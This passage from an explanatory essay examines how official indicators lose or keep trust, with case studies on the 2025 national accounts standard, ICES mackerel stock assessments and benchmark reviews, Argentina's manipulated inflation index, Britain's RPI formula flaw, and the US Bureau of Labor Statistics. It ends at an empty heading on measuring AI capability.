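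The working group consulted again in August and September 2023, on the full list of recommendations. In 2024 the UN Statistical Commission endorsed all of them except a proposal to treat marketing assets such as brands as investment (Harper and van de Ven, *Towards the 2025 SNA*, 2024). The editors had drafted all 39 chapters by early June and took comments on them until 13 September. The introductory chapter drew 54 comments from 22 respondents, and none raised a substantive problem with how it reflected the agreed recommendations (ISWGNA, *Report on the Outcome of the Global Consultation*, 2024). The earlier rounds had perhaps dealt with most objections by then, though 22 respondents is also a small number for a world standard.

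The UN Statistical Commission adopted the new edition in March 2025. *New Standards for Economic Data Aim to Sharpen View of Global Economy*, an article by IMF officials Klyuev and Tebrake, reports that the decision was unanimous. The procedure took five years and gave far more people a chance to object than in 1944, when nine statisticians from three countries settled many of the basic definitions among themselves.

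### What the new edition changes

The biggest digital change in the 2025 SNA is that it treats data as a produced asset. Suppose a supermarket spends €2 million on recording what its customers buy and uses the records for several years. Under the 2008 rules, statisticians counted the cost of organising such records in a database but not the cost of gathering them. Under the 2025 rules, the whole €2 million counts as investment and adds to GDP. Firms rarely sell such data, so statisticians have to value it by what it cost to produce, which means estimating how much of their working time employees spend on it.

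The new edition also defines artificial intelligence as a type of computer software and asks countries to show it separately. Software already counted as investment, so the change mainly makes spending on AI visible, without measuring what the systems can do.

Other changes deal with assets that did not fit well into the old categories. Crypto assets such as Bitcoin, which are nobody's debt, now count toward national wealth, but creating them does not add to GDP. Statisticians still value government services at cost, but the cost now includes a return on the buildings and equipment that governments use. This raises measured output without changing the services people receive, the kind of result Kuznets complained about.

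The new edition also gives more prominence to net domestic product, which deducts depreciation and which Klyuev and Tebrake put at 10 to 25 percent below GDP in most cases. In the patent example, it would rise by 8, compared with 20 for GDP. Using it would have reduced the distortion in Ireland's figures, but the EU's limits and contributions still depend on gross measures.

### Seventeen years between editions

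The 2025 SNA came out 17 years after its predecessor, a normal gap for the SNA, whose earlier main editions were 15, 25 and 15 years apart. Countries then need time to apply a new edition. The target for the 2025 SNA is 2029–30, though those dates are "only guidelines", according to ISWGNA minutes. A type of business that appeared in 2009 may therefore have no rules of its own in use for two decades.

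Many statistical offices cannot go much faster. Some governments worried about the cost of the new edition even as they adopted it, according to the UN Statistical Commission's *Report on the fifty-sixth session* (2025). In its *Report on the fifty-seventh session* (2026), the Commission acknowledged that some countries had still not implemented the 2008 edition.

A task team of statisticians from international organisations and national offices has proposed updating the SNA and related standards every five years. Tebrake presented the plan to government finance statisticians in May 2025, in *A Proposal for Maintaining and Updating International Macroeconomic and Environmental Statistical Standards*. Fortanier and Tebrake presented it to a world congress of statisticians that October, in *Development of a framework for future updates of macroeconomic statistical manuals*.

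If updates followed a fixed schedule, each could be smaller, and a question that missed one edition would wait only five years for the next. Nobody could suspect that a revision had started because some government disliked its figures. But a 2030 edition would arrive just as countries were supposed to finish applying the current one. The EU would also have to rewrite its binding version, and its members their inventories, about as often as Eurostat completes a cycle of checks. Frequent updates would probably work best if most changed only a few items and left the main totals alone.

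In March 2026 the UN Statistical Commission welcomed progress on how to maintain and update the standards, but did not commit to a five-year cycle. It also asked member states to review the mandate of the working group that runs the revisions, and expects their report by 2027.

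## Fish stock assessments and benchmark workshops since the 1990s

Since 2009, fisheries scientists in Europe have had a schedule for revising their methods, similar to the five-year schedule that national accountants are still debating. ICES, which gives scientific catch advice for the Northeast Atlantic, reviews how it assesses each main fish stock at a benchmark workshop and then aims to keep the agreed method for about three to five years. This is meant to keep arguments about method out of the annual advice meetings. The arrangement has been harder to maintain for mackerel than for most stocks. In 2019, an early review led ICES to more than double the mackerel catch it had advised months before.

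### From catches to an estimate of abundance

Nobody can count the fish in the sea, so scientists work out how many there must have been to produce the catches and survey results they observe. They follow year classes, each made up of the fish born in one year. Laboratory staff estimate the ages of sampled fish by counting growth rings in their ear bones, which shows how much of the catch came from each year class. A year class then shrinks according to:

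*N*<sub>next year</sub> = *N*<sub>this year</sub> × e<sup>−(*F* + *M*)</sup>

*N* is the number of fish, *F* is the death rate from fishing, and *M* is the death rate from everything else, such as predators and disease. Fishing causes a share *F* / (*F* + *M*) of the deaths.

Suppose surveys show that a year class is dying at a total rate of 0.40, so about a third of the fish die each year, and boats catch 206,000 of them in a year. The total rate is the sum of the natural death rate, *M*, and the fishing death rate, *F*. Scientists usually have to assume *M*, which is very hard to check because fish that die naturally leave little trace. If *M* is 0.15, then *F* is 0.25 and fishing causes 62.5 percent of the deaths. About 330,000 fish must have died, so the year class began the year with 1 million. If *M* is 0.25, fishing causes only 37.5 percent of the deaths, and the same data imply that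 the year class began with 1.67 million fish, two-thirds more.

A real assessment does this for all year classes at once. A computer model estimates the population history that best fits the catch records and surveys, giving more weight to sources that seem more reliable. For mackerel, the sources include an egg survey every three years, a summer trawl survey and tagged fish. The main result is an estimate of the spawning stock, the total weight of adult fish.

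Some of the inputs to stock assessments are poor. Experienced age readers agreed on the age of only about 41 percent of older mackerel, according to the report of the 2019 review, *Interbenchmark Workshop on the assessment of northeast Atlantic mackerel (IBPNEAMac)* (Nielsen, Campbell and colleagues, 2019). In that case the errors made little difference to the estimated stock.

### From an estimate to catch advice

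ICES compares the estimate with reference points. One is the fishing pressure that should give the largest sustainable catch in the long run. Another is a trigger level for the spawning stock. If the stock is below the trigger, ICES reduces the advised fishing pressure in proportion:

advised *F* = *F* for the largest sustainable catch × (spawning stock / trigger level)

There is also a lower limit, below which the stock may no longer produce enough young fish. The trigger is set above this limit to allow for error in the estimate. For mackerel, the trigger is 4.12 million tonnes, 34 percent above the limit of 3.07 million.

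ICES's advice for 2026, *Mackerel (Scomber scombrus) in subareas 1-8 and 14 and in divisions 9.a* (2025), put the spawning stock at 2.74 million tonnes, below both levels. The table shows the effect on the advised catch.

| Step | Fishing pressure | Catch in 2026 (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| Full pressure, for a stock above the trigger | 0.191 | 435,390 |
| Reduced in proportion: 0.191 × 2.74 / 4.12 | 0.127 | 299,010 |
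| Reduced again, to give an even chance of passing the limit by 2027 | 0.072 | 174,357 |

ICES advised the last figure. The reference points come from the same model as the stock estimate, so changing the method usually changes both.

### Choosing a method while the advice is due

Each year, a group of experts updates the assessment with new data and drafts the advice. If the same meeting also chooses the method, its members can see how much fish each option would allow their country's fleet to catch. Even if nobody is biased, they have little time to investigate a strange result. Mistakes can have serious consequences. In Canada, for example, scientists overestimated the northern cod stock in the 1980s, and the government had to close the fishery in 1992.

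Mackerel assessments have had this kind of trouble more than once. In 2013 the experts could no longer support their method, so ICES issued interim advice for 2014. It held a benchmark workshop in February 2014 and replaced the advice in May (ICES 2014). In 2018 the experts found that the assessment result depended heavily on data from tagged fish. They felt "ill prepared to explain the sensitivity", but the advice was due that autumn.

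Late data make the problem worse. *External Review of the Norwegian Institute of Marine Research Stock Assessment Processes* (Karp, Ianelli and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of capelin, a small fish whose survey finishes just before the fishing season opens. The rush to produce advice makes errors more likely to go unnoticed.

### How a benchmark workshop works

ICES reformed its advisory system in 2007 and ran the first benchmark workshops in 2009. The workshops are meant to improve methods "outside of the annual assessment environment", according to *WKDEM*, ICES's announcement of one of them.

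The process starts with a list of known problems. For example, the Pelagic Advisory Council (2025), which represents the fishing industry and other interest groups, reported that the list before the 2025 mackerel workshop included a poor fit to the egg survey and revisions of up to 2 million tonnes to past stock estimates. A data workshop then checks the inputs, and fishing and environmental groups can submit evidence. At a later assessment workshop, scientists compare models and choose one.

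Outside experts review the work throughout, and anyone with relevant expertise or an interest in the stock can attend. The group writes the agreed method into a document called a stock annex, which an ICES official calls a "recipe book" in *'X' marks the stock* (ICES, 2014). In the following years, the annual expert group applies that method with new data added.

Not every change needs a full workshop, so ICES now has three levels of review.

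| Level | Suitable for | Reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Expert group | Small technical changes | The expert group |
| Review | One or two larger issues, such as a corrected data series or a new assumption about natural deaths | Scientists from outside the expert group |
| Full benchmark workshop | The whole method, its data and its assumptions | External experts, throughout the process |

The middle level generally takes a year and the full process takes longer. A Benchmark Oversight Group recommends which stocks should have a full workshop, considering the risks, the time since the last one, and whether the scientists are ready. ICES's Advisory Committee makes the decision and approves the results.

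ICES also has a public code archive, the Transparent Assessment Framework, which lets outsiders download an assessment's data and scripts and rerun it. The files stay private until ICES has released the advice, so outsiders can find a mistake only after the number is in use. In February 2020, the archive fully covered 50 of more than 200 stocks and partly covered another 41 (Magnusson 2020, in *ICES Fisheries Advice*).

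The process doesn't always run as planned. The 2025 plaice workshop did not get through its list of problems and left the Baltic stock annex to be written later (Angelini, Berg and colleagues, 2025, *Benchmark workshop for selected plaice stocks (WKBPLAICE)*). Mackerel had full benchmark workshops in 2014, 2017 and 2025, with eight years between the last two.

### The American version

SEDAR (Southeast Data, Assessment, and Review), a similar process in the south-eastern United States, began in 2002. It also has a data stage, an assessment stage and a review, all open to the public. Its outside reviewers usually see the assessment after it is finished, and they can reject it. ICES reviewers can catch a mistake earlier, but they may be judging choices they helped make.

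A standard SEDAR assessment uses one process to approve the method and produce the stock estimate for setting catch limits, so participants know what the method implies for catches when they choose it. SEDAR has sometimes avoided this by developing the method in a "research track" and producing the advice in a later "operational" assessment.

The American advice also has more legal force. Scientists on a committee of the regional fishery council recommend a maximum catch, and federal law forbids the council from setting a higher limit. No such rule binds the governments that receive ICES's mackerel advice.

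### Measuring how much estimates change

One way to test a method is to remove the last year of data, run the model again, then remove two years, and so on. If the method is stable, its estimate for a given year should not change much when later data arrive. Mohn's rho, which the Canadian scientist Robert Mohn proposed in 1999, is the average relative change over *n* such reruns:

ρ = (1/*n*) × Σ (estimate without later data − estimate with all data) / estimate with all data

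The table gives an invented example for a stock with data up to 2025.

| Last year of data in the rerun | Estimate for that year (thousand tonnes) | Estimate for that year with all data | Relative difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 92 | 80 | 0.15 |
| 2023 | 117 | 90 | 0.30 |
| 2022 | 130 | 100 | 0.30 |

Here ρ is 0.25, so the model has tended to overestimate the current stock by about a quarter. For long-lived species, fisheries scientists commonly treat values above 0.20 or below −0.15 as a warning. For short-lived species, whose numbers vary more, the usual limits are 0.30 and −0.22. When a value falls outside these limits, scientists look for the cause. If they cannot find one, they may reject the assessment or divide the latest estimate by 1 + ρ. In this example, an estimate of 75,000 tonnes for 2025 would drop to 60,000.

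A low ρ can be misleading because large revisions in opposite directions cancel out. All the reruns also use the same model, so ρ cannot detect an error they share, such as a wrong assumption about natural deaths.

### The mackerel review of 2019

In autumn 2018 ICES advised a mackerel catch of no more than 318,403 tonnes for 2019. This was 42 percent below its advice for 2018 and 68 percent below the total that governments had allowed that year.

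The dispute was mainly about tags. Scientists release tagged mackerel off Ireland, and scanners in fish factories detect the tags in later catches. If they release 10,000 tagged fish and the scanners find one tag in every 100,000 fish, the stock should contain about a billion fish. But if half the tags have fallen out, the stock is only about 500 million.

In the mackerel data, fish caught several years after tagging implied a larger stock at the time of release than fish caught soon afterwards. By 2018 there were many late recaptures from the 2011 and 2012 releases, but there could be none yet from recent releases. This made the stock in the early years look too large relative to later years, so the model showed a decline that may not have happened. The tag data also strongly influenced the model simply because there were so many data points.

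The reviewers and scientists who met between December 2018 and March 2019 could not determine the cause. Tags might have fallen out or stopped working, or tagged fish might not have mixed evenly with the rest of the stock. They decided to use only fish that were at least five years old at release, had been tagged in 2013 or later and were caught again within two years. This kept about 85 percent of the recaptured tags but only a quarter of the data points. They also changed how the model handled catches of very young fish, but this change affected the stock estimate much less.

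| | Before the review | After the review |
|---|---|---|
| Tag data points | 208 | 49 |
| Spawning stock in 2018 | just above 2 million tonnes | just under 4 million tonnes |
| Trigger level | 2.57 million tonnes | 2.50 million tonnes |
| Fishing pressure for the largest sustainable catch | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| Advised catch for 2019 | 318,403 tonnes | 770,358 tonnes |

The stock had apparently been below its trigger and was now well above it, so the reduction in fishing pressure no longer applied.

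At first ICES planned to use the new method only for its 2020 advice. It published the review on 4 April 2019 and said its existing advice had not changed (ICES, *Reviewing stock assessment methods for Northeast Atlantic mackerel*, 2019). Eight days later the Pelagic Advisory Council asked the European Commission to request a revision (Raakjær, *Request for revised NEA mackerel catch advice for 2019*, 2019). In the same letter, the council warned that catches had been well above the advice for years. ICES issued the higher figure on 15 May in response to a request from Norway (ICES, *Norway special request for revised 2019 advice on mackerel (Scomber scombrus)*, 2019).

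Governments followed neither the original advice nor the revised advice. Oireachtas' *Tuesday, 23 July 2019* (2019), a record of the Irish parliament, reports that the EU, Norway and the Faroe Islands had responded to the low original advice with a cut of only 20 percent and a request for the review. After the revision they met twice but could not agree on a higher quota. Boats from all countries caught 838,441 tonnes in 2019, more than even the revised advice recommended.

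### A dissent and the group's reply

Seven of the 30 listed participants worked for fishing companies or associations. The outside reviewers saw no sign of strong political agendas, but complained that their role was unclear and that nobody had given them an organised set of documents. They accepted the decision to discard tag data as a "pragmatic short-term solution" and recommended experiments to test whether mackerel were losing their tags.

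One participant, Jens Christian Holst, thought the stock was much larger than the group's model showed. The model used a survival rate of about 40 percent for fish with the older steel tags and about 10 percent for fish with the newer electronic ones. Holst pointed to a 2018 experiment in which survival did not differ between the old and new ways of catching and releasing fish for tagging. With a single rate, the estimated spawning stock was about 2.5 times larger. He accused the group of caring too much about how well the model fitted the data and of ignoring the experiment.

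The group answered that the model's "survival rate" also included the effects of lost tags and scanning errors, which could differ between the two kinds of tag. With a single rate for both, the model fitted the data badly and its estimates changed a great deal when scientists removed recent years of data.

Holst fairly objected that the group had discarded data because of a bias it could not explain. But his alternative failed the available tests, and the reply gives a plausible reason for the two rates. ICES printed both statements in the review, so later readers could see what remained in doubt.

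### Six more years of revisions

The 2019 revision was one of five within-year changes to the mackerel advice in six years, according to ICES's *Creating a research roadmap for Northeast Atlantic mackerel* (2019). Paul Fernandes of the University of Aberdeen called it unacceptable that the assessment of such a valuable stock "doubles with a mere tweak of one source of data". He thought the fishery, worth more than €1 billion a year at first sale, needed more research money. He also warned that the experts best able to judge a survey may favour keeping it. The Boskin Commission had a similar problem when its members relied on their own studies of prices.

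The advice rose once more, for 2020, and then fell every year. Catches stayed above it throughout.

| Year | Final advice (tonnes) | Catch (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 550,948 | 1,023,779 |
| 2019 | 770,358 | 838,441 |
| 2020 | 922,064 | 1,031,828 |
| 2021 | 852,284 | 1,082,656 |
| 2022 | 794,920 | 1,046,702 |
| 2023 | 782,066 | 1,056,526 |
| 2024 | 739,386 | 897,701 |
| 2025 | 576,958 | 755,143 (expected) |

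The countries could not agree on how to share the fish, so they set their own quotas, and since 2010 the combined catch has exceeded the advice by 39 percent on average. A better assessment could not have resolved that disagreement.

The 2025 benchmark workshop changed the method again. It treated the tags as an index of abundance instead of using each recapture result directly, and replaced a single natural death rate of 0.15 with rates that vary by age. The estimated spawning stock rose by 60 percent, mostly because of the new death rates, according to Bartolino, Bjarnason and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark workshop on mackerel and Norwegian spring-spawning herring (WKBMACNSSH)*.

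The advised catch for the following year nevertheless fell by 70 percent. The workshop had raised the trigger and the limit along with the estimate, so the higher estimate didn't mean the stock was in better condition. The stock was also shrinking and had dropped below its new limit.

### Does review make assessments more accurate?

Nobody knows the true number of fish, so it is hard to show that review brings estimates closer to it. Most of the evidence concerns consistency. In 2019, the first change to the tag data made the mackerel estimates less stable, but the final version was more stable than that first revision. By December 2024, large revisions were again listed as a problem. The 2025 workshop reduced them, and its estimates were higher but followed much the same trend as before. This suggests the assessment is better at showing whether the stock is growing or shrinking than how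 large it is.

As with Regnault's thermometers, consistent results may still be wrong. Simulation offers a stronger test because scientists know the true size of a simulated population. For plaice in the western English Channel, the 2025 workshop built 14 simulated populations and used them to test rules for setting the catch. The rule it chose allowed larger catches than the previous one, while the standard ICES rule did not fully meet the safety requirement. These results are good evidence for the new rule if real plaice behave like at least some of the simulated populations.

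### Fixed methods and early reviews

A fixed method can preserve an error that people already suspect. In 2019 Holst argued that natural deaths among mackerel had probably increased, and the outside reviewers noted that the group had tested its assumed natural death rate less than it had tested the tag data. The group replied that the subject was outside its instructions. ICES kept the old rate until 2025, when changing it affected the stock estimate more than any other change did. The delay probably distorted the advice less than the 60 percent figure suggests, because the reference points moved in the same direction.

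An early review can correct an error sooner, but people are most likely to ask for one when they dislike the result. The 2019 mackerel review had a sound scientific origin because the expert group itself asked for it. Early reviews don't always favour the fleet. An early review of western horse mackerel the same year raised the trigger level and lowered the target fishing pressure, which led to a large cut in the advised catch, according to *Working group on widely distributed stocks (WGWIDE)*.

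Allowing early reviews seems better than forbidding them, because keeping a method that has visibly failed would also damage trust. The greater risk is that an early review is too narrow. A fixed threshold for starting an early review, such as a limit on ρ, would make it harder to ask for one just because the advised catch is low.

Karp and colleagues recommended in 2020 that ICES reviews follow regular, published schedules. ICES's *Benchmarks* now lists workshops reporting up to 2028, including some on the accidental capture of other species and on vulnerable seabed habitats. It also lists a middle-level review of Northern Shelf cod that ran from September 2025 to August 2026.

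### What the annual meetings still decide

A stock annex leaves some choices open, and one of them had a large effect on the mackerel advice for 2026. To forecast the stock, scientists must assume how many young fish will join it. The expert group based its assumption on the years since 2014. Because ICES had new guidelines for stocks below their limit, the group that drafts the final advice used only the years since 2017, when fewer young fish had survived. According to the Pelagic Advisory Council's *PelAC MIRIA Statement 2026* (2026), this change cut the advised catch from 299,010 tonnes to 174,357.

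ICES had reason to be cautious because the stock was below its limit. But the choice reduced the advised catch by 42 percent, after a benchmark workshop was supposed to have settled the method. Britain, Norway, Iceland and the Faroe Islands then set the total catch for 2026 at 299,010 tonnes, according to the *Agreed record of fisheries consultations*. They rejected ICES's advice but chose a figure from its table of alternatives.

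On 30 September 2026 ICES advised a mackerel catch of 352,938 tonnes for 2027, twice its previous advice. It now estimated the spawning stock at 3.2 million tonnes, according to *Industry welcomes mackerel stock increase* (Strong, 2026). *North Atlantic Mackerel Catch Advice More Than Doubles* (Jonassen, 2026) attributes the increase in advised catch to the stock having risen above its limit. Following the advice would still mean cutting the actual catch by 11 percent, according to *Scientists advise cutting mackerel catch* (NewsIreland.EU, 2026).

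Ian Gatt, who chairs a Scottish industry group, said the improvement vindicated the governments' choice of quota. The 2025 forecasts give little support for this. They put the 2026 spawning stock at no more than 2.78 million tonnes even if boats caught nothing that year, so most of the increase probably came from new data rather than the quota.

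## Official statistics that lost or regained trust, 2007–2026

The governments of mackerel-fishing countries openly rejected ICES's advice but did not interfere with its stock estimate. Argentina's government disliked the country's reported inflation rate, and in January 2007 it took control of INDEC, the national statistics institute. It dismissed the people responsible for the consumer price index and continued to publish the index.

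Political interference like this can make a settled indicator lose trust. So can a shortage of money or staff that prevents an agency from measuring properly, a growing problem at the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. Laws and contracts can also force the compiler to keep using a method it knows is faulty, as they did with Britain's Retail Prices Index. Outsiders may struggle to tell these problems apart, but each needs a different remedy.

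### Argentina's false inflation rate

Argentine inflation passed 12 percent in 2006, and subsidies and price controls failed to contain it. In 2007 the official rate stayed below 9.7 percent, while surveys of expected inflation reached 30 percent by the end of the year. Economists and provincial governments published their own, higher figures. The government said their samples were too small, and in February 2011 it fined several economists and threatened them with prison if they continued.

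The most convincing evidence came from abroad. Cavallo (2013), in *Online and Official Price Indexes*, used software to record supermarkets' online prices every day between October 2007 and March 2011, in Argentina and four other Latin American countries. In Chile, online prices rose 3.00 percent a year, compared with an official rate of 3.19 percent for the same kinds of goods. The online and official rates were 27.43 and 29.38 percent in Venezuela, but 20.14 and 8.38 percent in Argentina. Over the whole period, Argentina's online index more than doubled, while the official one rose 35 percent.

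One supermarket might be unusual, so Cavallo repeated the comparison with a smaller shop that had richer customers, then with only goods under price controls, then with the list of basic foods that INDEC used to measure extreme poverty. The gap between his figures and the official ones remained each time. American unions had also published figures far above the official ones in 1944, but the unions were partly measuring something broader than the official index did. Cavallo used INDEC's own categories and weights, so a different definition of the cost of living could not explain the gap he found.

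Cavallo also found that an index built from one-third of the online inflation rate closely matched the official index. This suggests that officials changed the final total, although he could not observe how they did it. The false index distorted other indicators too. When he adjusted the poverty line for online prices, he estimated a poverty rate of 25.9 percent in early 2011, compared with the official 9.9 percent.

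People who could choose another measure of inflation stopped relying on the official index. Even the government raised the minimum wage by about 25 percent in both 2011 and 2012, in line with Cavallo's estimates. Inflation-linked bonds still followed the official index, which reduced what the government owed on them. The index had lost one of the five marks of a settled indicator, an independent compiler. INDEC still had a written method, but outsiders could no longer trust the agency to follow it.

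### Argentina rebuilds the index, then delays an update

Members of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) must supply it with accurate data. In July 2011 the IMF found Argentina in breach of this duty over its price index and GDP data. It formally censured the country on 1 February 2013 (IMF, 2013). That December it set deadlines for specific corrections, according to Public Finance Focus' *Argentina’s deadline to improve economic data extended by IMF*. The first, a new national price index, was due by the end of March 2014, and the last were due in February 2015.

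The censure outlasted these deadlines. Mauricio Macri became president in December 2015 and replaced INDEC's leadership. The IMF (2016) lifted the censure the following November and praised the authorities for improving the data "in such a short period". The IMF had defined what counted as a repair, and its approval gave outsiders a reason to believe the new figures. But the repair seems to have depended on a government that wanted accurate statistics. Cavallo's project, Inflación Verdadera, stopped publishing its alternative index for Argentina in February 2018.

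The recovered trust was fragile. The rebuilt index still used a basket of goods from 2004. INDEC planned to switch to weights from a 2017–18 spending survey, and the IMF helped with the work. According to the Buenos Aires Times (2026), the new index was due in mid-2025 but was postponed to January 2026. INDEC set its first release for 10 February.

Eight days before that date, INDEC's head, Marco Lavagna, resigned. The economy minister, Luis Caputo, postponed the new index "until the disinflation process is consolidated" (MercoPress, 2026). The news hurt Argentine assets the next day (Otaola, 2026, *Tension over inflationary data casts shadow over Argentine financial market*). An INDEC employee told the Buenos Aires Herald that it felt like 2007 again (*Argentina’s INDEC head steps down amid controversy over new inflation index*). In the American Statistical Association's *LinkedIn post on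 Argentina CPI situation* (2026), statisticians complained that the government was "once again interfering" and said the new method had been ready for over a year.

Caputo denied any interference and called the resignation friendly, according to the Buenos Aires Times' *Government denies interference after INDEC chief’s departure* (2026). He also said the new weights would make "virtually no difference".

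In 2007 officials published false figures, whereas in 2026 they kept an outdated method that anyone could inspect, so the comparison between the two goes too far. The 2026 decision damaged scheduled review, because the minister made the date of a change in method depend on what the index showed. If the new weights really made so little difference, the government lost credibility and gained almost nothing by keeping the old ones.

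### A British index with a known flaw

Britain's Retail Prices Index (RPI) is the country's oldest measure of consumer prices. When its compiler, the Office for National Statistics (ONS), combines the prices of similar items, it often uses the Carli formula, an ordinary average of the price changes. The Office for National Statistics (2018) illustrates the problem with two products. One goes from £10 to £12.50 and back to £10. The other goes from £20 to £10 and back to £20. The index multiplies the average change in the first period by the average change in the second:

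½(1.25 + 0.50) × ½(0.80 + 2.00) = 0.875 × 1.40 = 1.225

Both prices are back where they started, but the index has risen 22.5 percent. The geometric mean, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics adopted for most of its index in 1999, shows no change.

The formula adds about 0.7 percentage points a year to RPI inflation compared with CPIH, the ONS's preferred index, which includes homeowners' housing costs. After ten years, that makes a payment linked to the RPI about 7 percent larger. The RPI has other faults, such as using house prices to estimate what homeowners spend on major repairs.

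In 2010 the ONS improved its data collection by enlarging its sample of clothing prices, but this made the flaw worse. The effect of the formula grew from 0.5 to 0.8 points, according to the House of Lords Economic Affairs Committee. For about 20 types of clothing, the Carli formula showed prices more than doubling between 2010 and 2018, although the typical price rose by no more than about half.

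In 2012 the National Statistician, who heads the ONS, consulted users about changing the formula, then decided to keep it because bondholders and others with long contracts wanted continuity. The UK Statistics Authority's *Assessment of compliance with the Code of Practice for Official Statistics* (2013) withdrew the index's status as a National Statistic, the official badge of quality. The authority, which oversees the ONS, objected that the method fell below international practice and that the ONS had frozen it, but supported the freeze for the sake of existing users.

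A 2007 act made a later correction difficult. It requires the authority to publish the RPI every month, and it gave the Chancellor of the Exchequer, the finance minister, a veto over changes that would seriously harm holders of certain government bonds, the last of which matures in 2030. By 2019 the authority and the Treasury had reached a stalemate. The authority told the House of Lords committee that it had not asked for consent because it expected a refusal, and the Treasury said it could not act without a request.

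Scheduled outside review could not correct the RPI. Expert reviewers agreed in 2013 and 2015 that its formula was unsuitable, but the ONS kept using it. Routine use in law and contracts kept the index in place even after the ONS advised people to stop using it.

### Who gains and loses in 2030

From February 2030 the ONS will calculate the RPI using the methods and data of CPIH. HM Treasury and the UK Statistics Authority's *A Response to the Consultation on the Reform to Retail Prices Index* (2020) shows how the change would have worked in 2017. The RPI stood at 265.5 in January, and the new method gave 0.6 percent growth in February, so the February value would have been 267.1. The index keeps its existing level and only its future growth changes, so nobody has to repay past gains.

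The new method should make the RPI rise more slowly, which affects people differently.

| Group | Likely effect |
|---|---|
| Holders of RPI-linked government bonds that mature after the change | Lower interest and repayments |
| The Treasury | Lower debt costs |
| Rail passengers and student borrowers | Slower rises in fares and loan interest, where these still follow the RPI |
| Pensioners whose payments follow the RPI | About 4 to 5 percent less income over retirement, for someone aged 65 in 2020 |
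| Pension funds with RPI-linked bonds that owe pensions linked to another index | Assets lose value but obligations do not |

Britain had £429 billion of index-linked bonds in 2018–19, according to the Office for Budget Responsibility, the official budget forecaster. The House of Lords committee estimated that the 2010 clothing change had given bondholders about £1 billion a year in extra interest.

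Most bondholders who replied to the consultation wanted compensation. The government refused because the bonds' payments are linked to the RPI and will remain so. About a tenth of all respondents suggested setting the new RPI equal to CPIH plus a fixed amount, often one percentage point. This was the opposite of the American "CPI minus X". The authority answered that adding a fixed amount had no statistical basis.

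Some experts, including the Royal Statistical Society, also opposed the new method. The Society thought the RPI was closer to a cost-of-living index than CPIH, and preferred new indices based on households' actual costs. The 2030 change will remove an arithmetical flaw, but it will also impose one side's view of what the index should measure.

Investors have had years to adjust, and the Office for Budget Responsibility (2024) thinks bond prices already reflect at least part of the change. The government promised in 2018 not to introduce new uses of the RPI, but it kept many old ones. The journalist Chris Giles told the UK Parliament that ministers tended to raise benefits in line with the lower CPI and charge student borrowers according to the RPI. New measures are gradually replacing the RPI, but it has not regained its reputation.

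### The dismissal of an American commissioner

In August 2025 the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that the United States had gained only 73,000 jobs in July. It also cut its estimates for May and June by a combined 258,000, according to Fox Business' *White House pulls nomination of E.J. Antoni to head Bureau of Labor*. The bureau routinely revises its job figures as late replies from employers arrive. Offering no evidence, President Donald Trump accused the commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, of manipulating the figures and fired her. The Senate had confirmed her by 86 votes to 8 the year before, with support from JD Vance, now Trump's vice president, according to Fortune (2025).

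The commissioner is also responsible for the consumer price index, so economists worried about that index too. The administration had already disbanded the outside boards that advised the bureau. This weakened independence and outside review, two marks of a settled indicator.

A year later, Mutikani (2026) reported in *Veteran economist, insider Matsumoto wins Senate approval as BLS commissioner* that there was still no evidence that anyone had manipulated the data. The bureau had kept reporting bad news, including job losses and a jump in inflation. On 7 August 2026 it published its largest downward revisions to job figures since those that led to McEntarfer's dismissal. Hours later the Senate voted 51 to 47 to confirm Brett Matsumoto, an inflation expert who had joined the bureau in 2015, as commissioner.

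Erica Groshen, a former commissioner, said Matsumoto's background made her much less worried than she had been about Trump's first nominee, a conservative critic of the bureau. Matsumoto promised that career staff would approve any change in method and announce it in advance with supporting research. The bureau had followed much the same procedure for its 1999 formula change.

Better leadership cannot replace money and staff. The bureau has been underfunded for years, under both parties. In 2025 it cut the sample of prices it collects for the consumer price index and stopped publishing about 350 producer price indexes. By early 2026 more than a third of its senior posts were vacant, and most of the jobs it later advertised were entry-level. When the bureau cannot collect a price, it estimates, or imputes, the change from similar items, and it has had to do this more often. None of the five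 marks covers funding, yet an agency with a sound written method and honest staff can still collect too few prices.

### A month without prices

The US federal government shut down from 1 October to 12 November 2025 because Congress had not approved its funding. The Bureau of Labor Statistics collected almost no prices for October and did not publish a consumer price index for the month. O'Trakoun (2025), in *Phantom Figures*, an article for the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, called the gap unprecedented.

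The bureau normally imputes a missing price from the prices of similar items in the same month, but for October it had none. Its rule in that case is to use the last price collected, so for most goods the bureau reused September prices. The resulting error largely disappeared once the bureau had collected actual prices in November.

Rents took longer to recover, because the bureau visits each group of homes only every six months. It takes the rise over those six months and converts it to a monthly rate by taking the sixth root. The homes due in October had last reported in April, so the bureau reused their April rents and recorded no increase. When it visited them again in April 2026, it had a full year's rise to convert:

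rents rising 3% a year, normal month: (1.03<sup>½</sup>)<sup>1/6</sup> = 1.0025

April 2026: 1.03<sup>1/6</sup> = 1.0049

The April increase was about twice the normal size and made up for October. Until then, the official figures had understated annual rent inflation by roughly 0.25 to 0.55 percentage points, depending on how one estimates the missing rents. The Bureau of Labor Statistics tested several alternatives and found that all of them reached nearly the same level as the published index by April.

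The Bureau of Labor Statistics knew that zero rent growth was unlikely. In *2025 federal government shutdown impact on the Consumer Price Index*, it explained that changing its software would have delayed later releases, and that a new method would have required public comment. It also feared that people might see a last-minute judgement as manipulation. This fits Porter's account of why distrusted officials keep to fixed rules. Following the rule was probably right, since the error was temporary and the bureau had already faced one accusation of rigging its figures.

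Users have worked around the gap without abandoning the index. The Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, for example, used its own forecasting model to fill in the missing monthly inflation rate (*Inflation Nowcasting Model Methodological Approach to Missing October and November 2025 CPI*, 2025). Social Security also kept using the index. Its pension increases depend only on the index for July to September, so the missing October figure did not enter the calculation for 2027, and the rent error had gone by then.

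Some effects of the shutdown lasted through 2026. The bureau could not publish a 12-month inflation rate for October 2026 because it had no index for October 2025 (The Rational Moderate, *Why October Has No 12-Month Inflation Rate This Year*, 2026). The shutdown also interrupted the survey of household spending that supplies the index's weights. In May 2026 the bureau held two public meetings with outside experts on how to handle that gap, so it was again getting outside advice, at least on this question.

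Its independence was less certain. The administration planned to remove job protections from an estimated 50,000 federal employees whose work it considered relevant to policy. Groshen feared the plan would include statisticians, who produce numbers that affect policy but do not make policy.

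## How AI capability is measured and why results are disputed, 2023–2026

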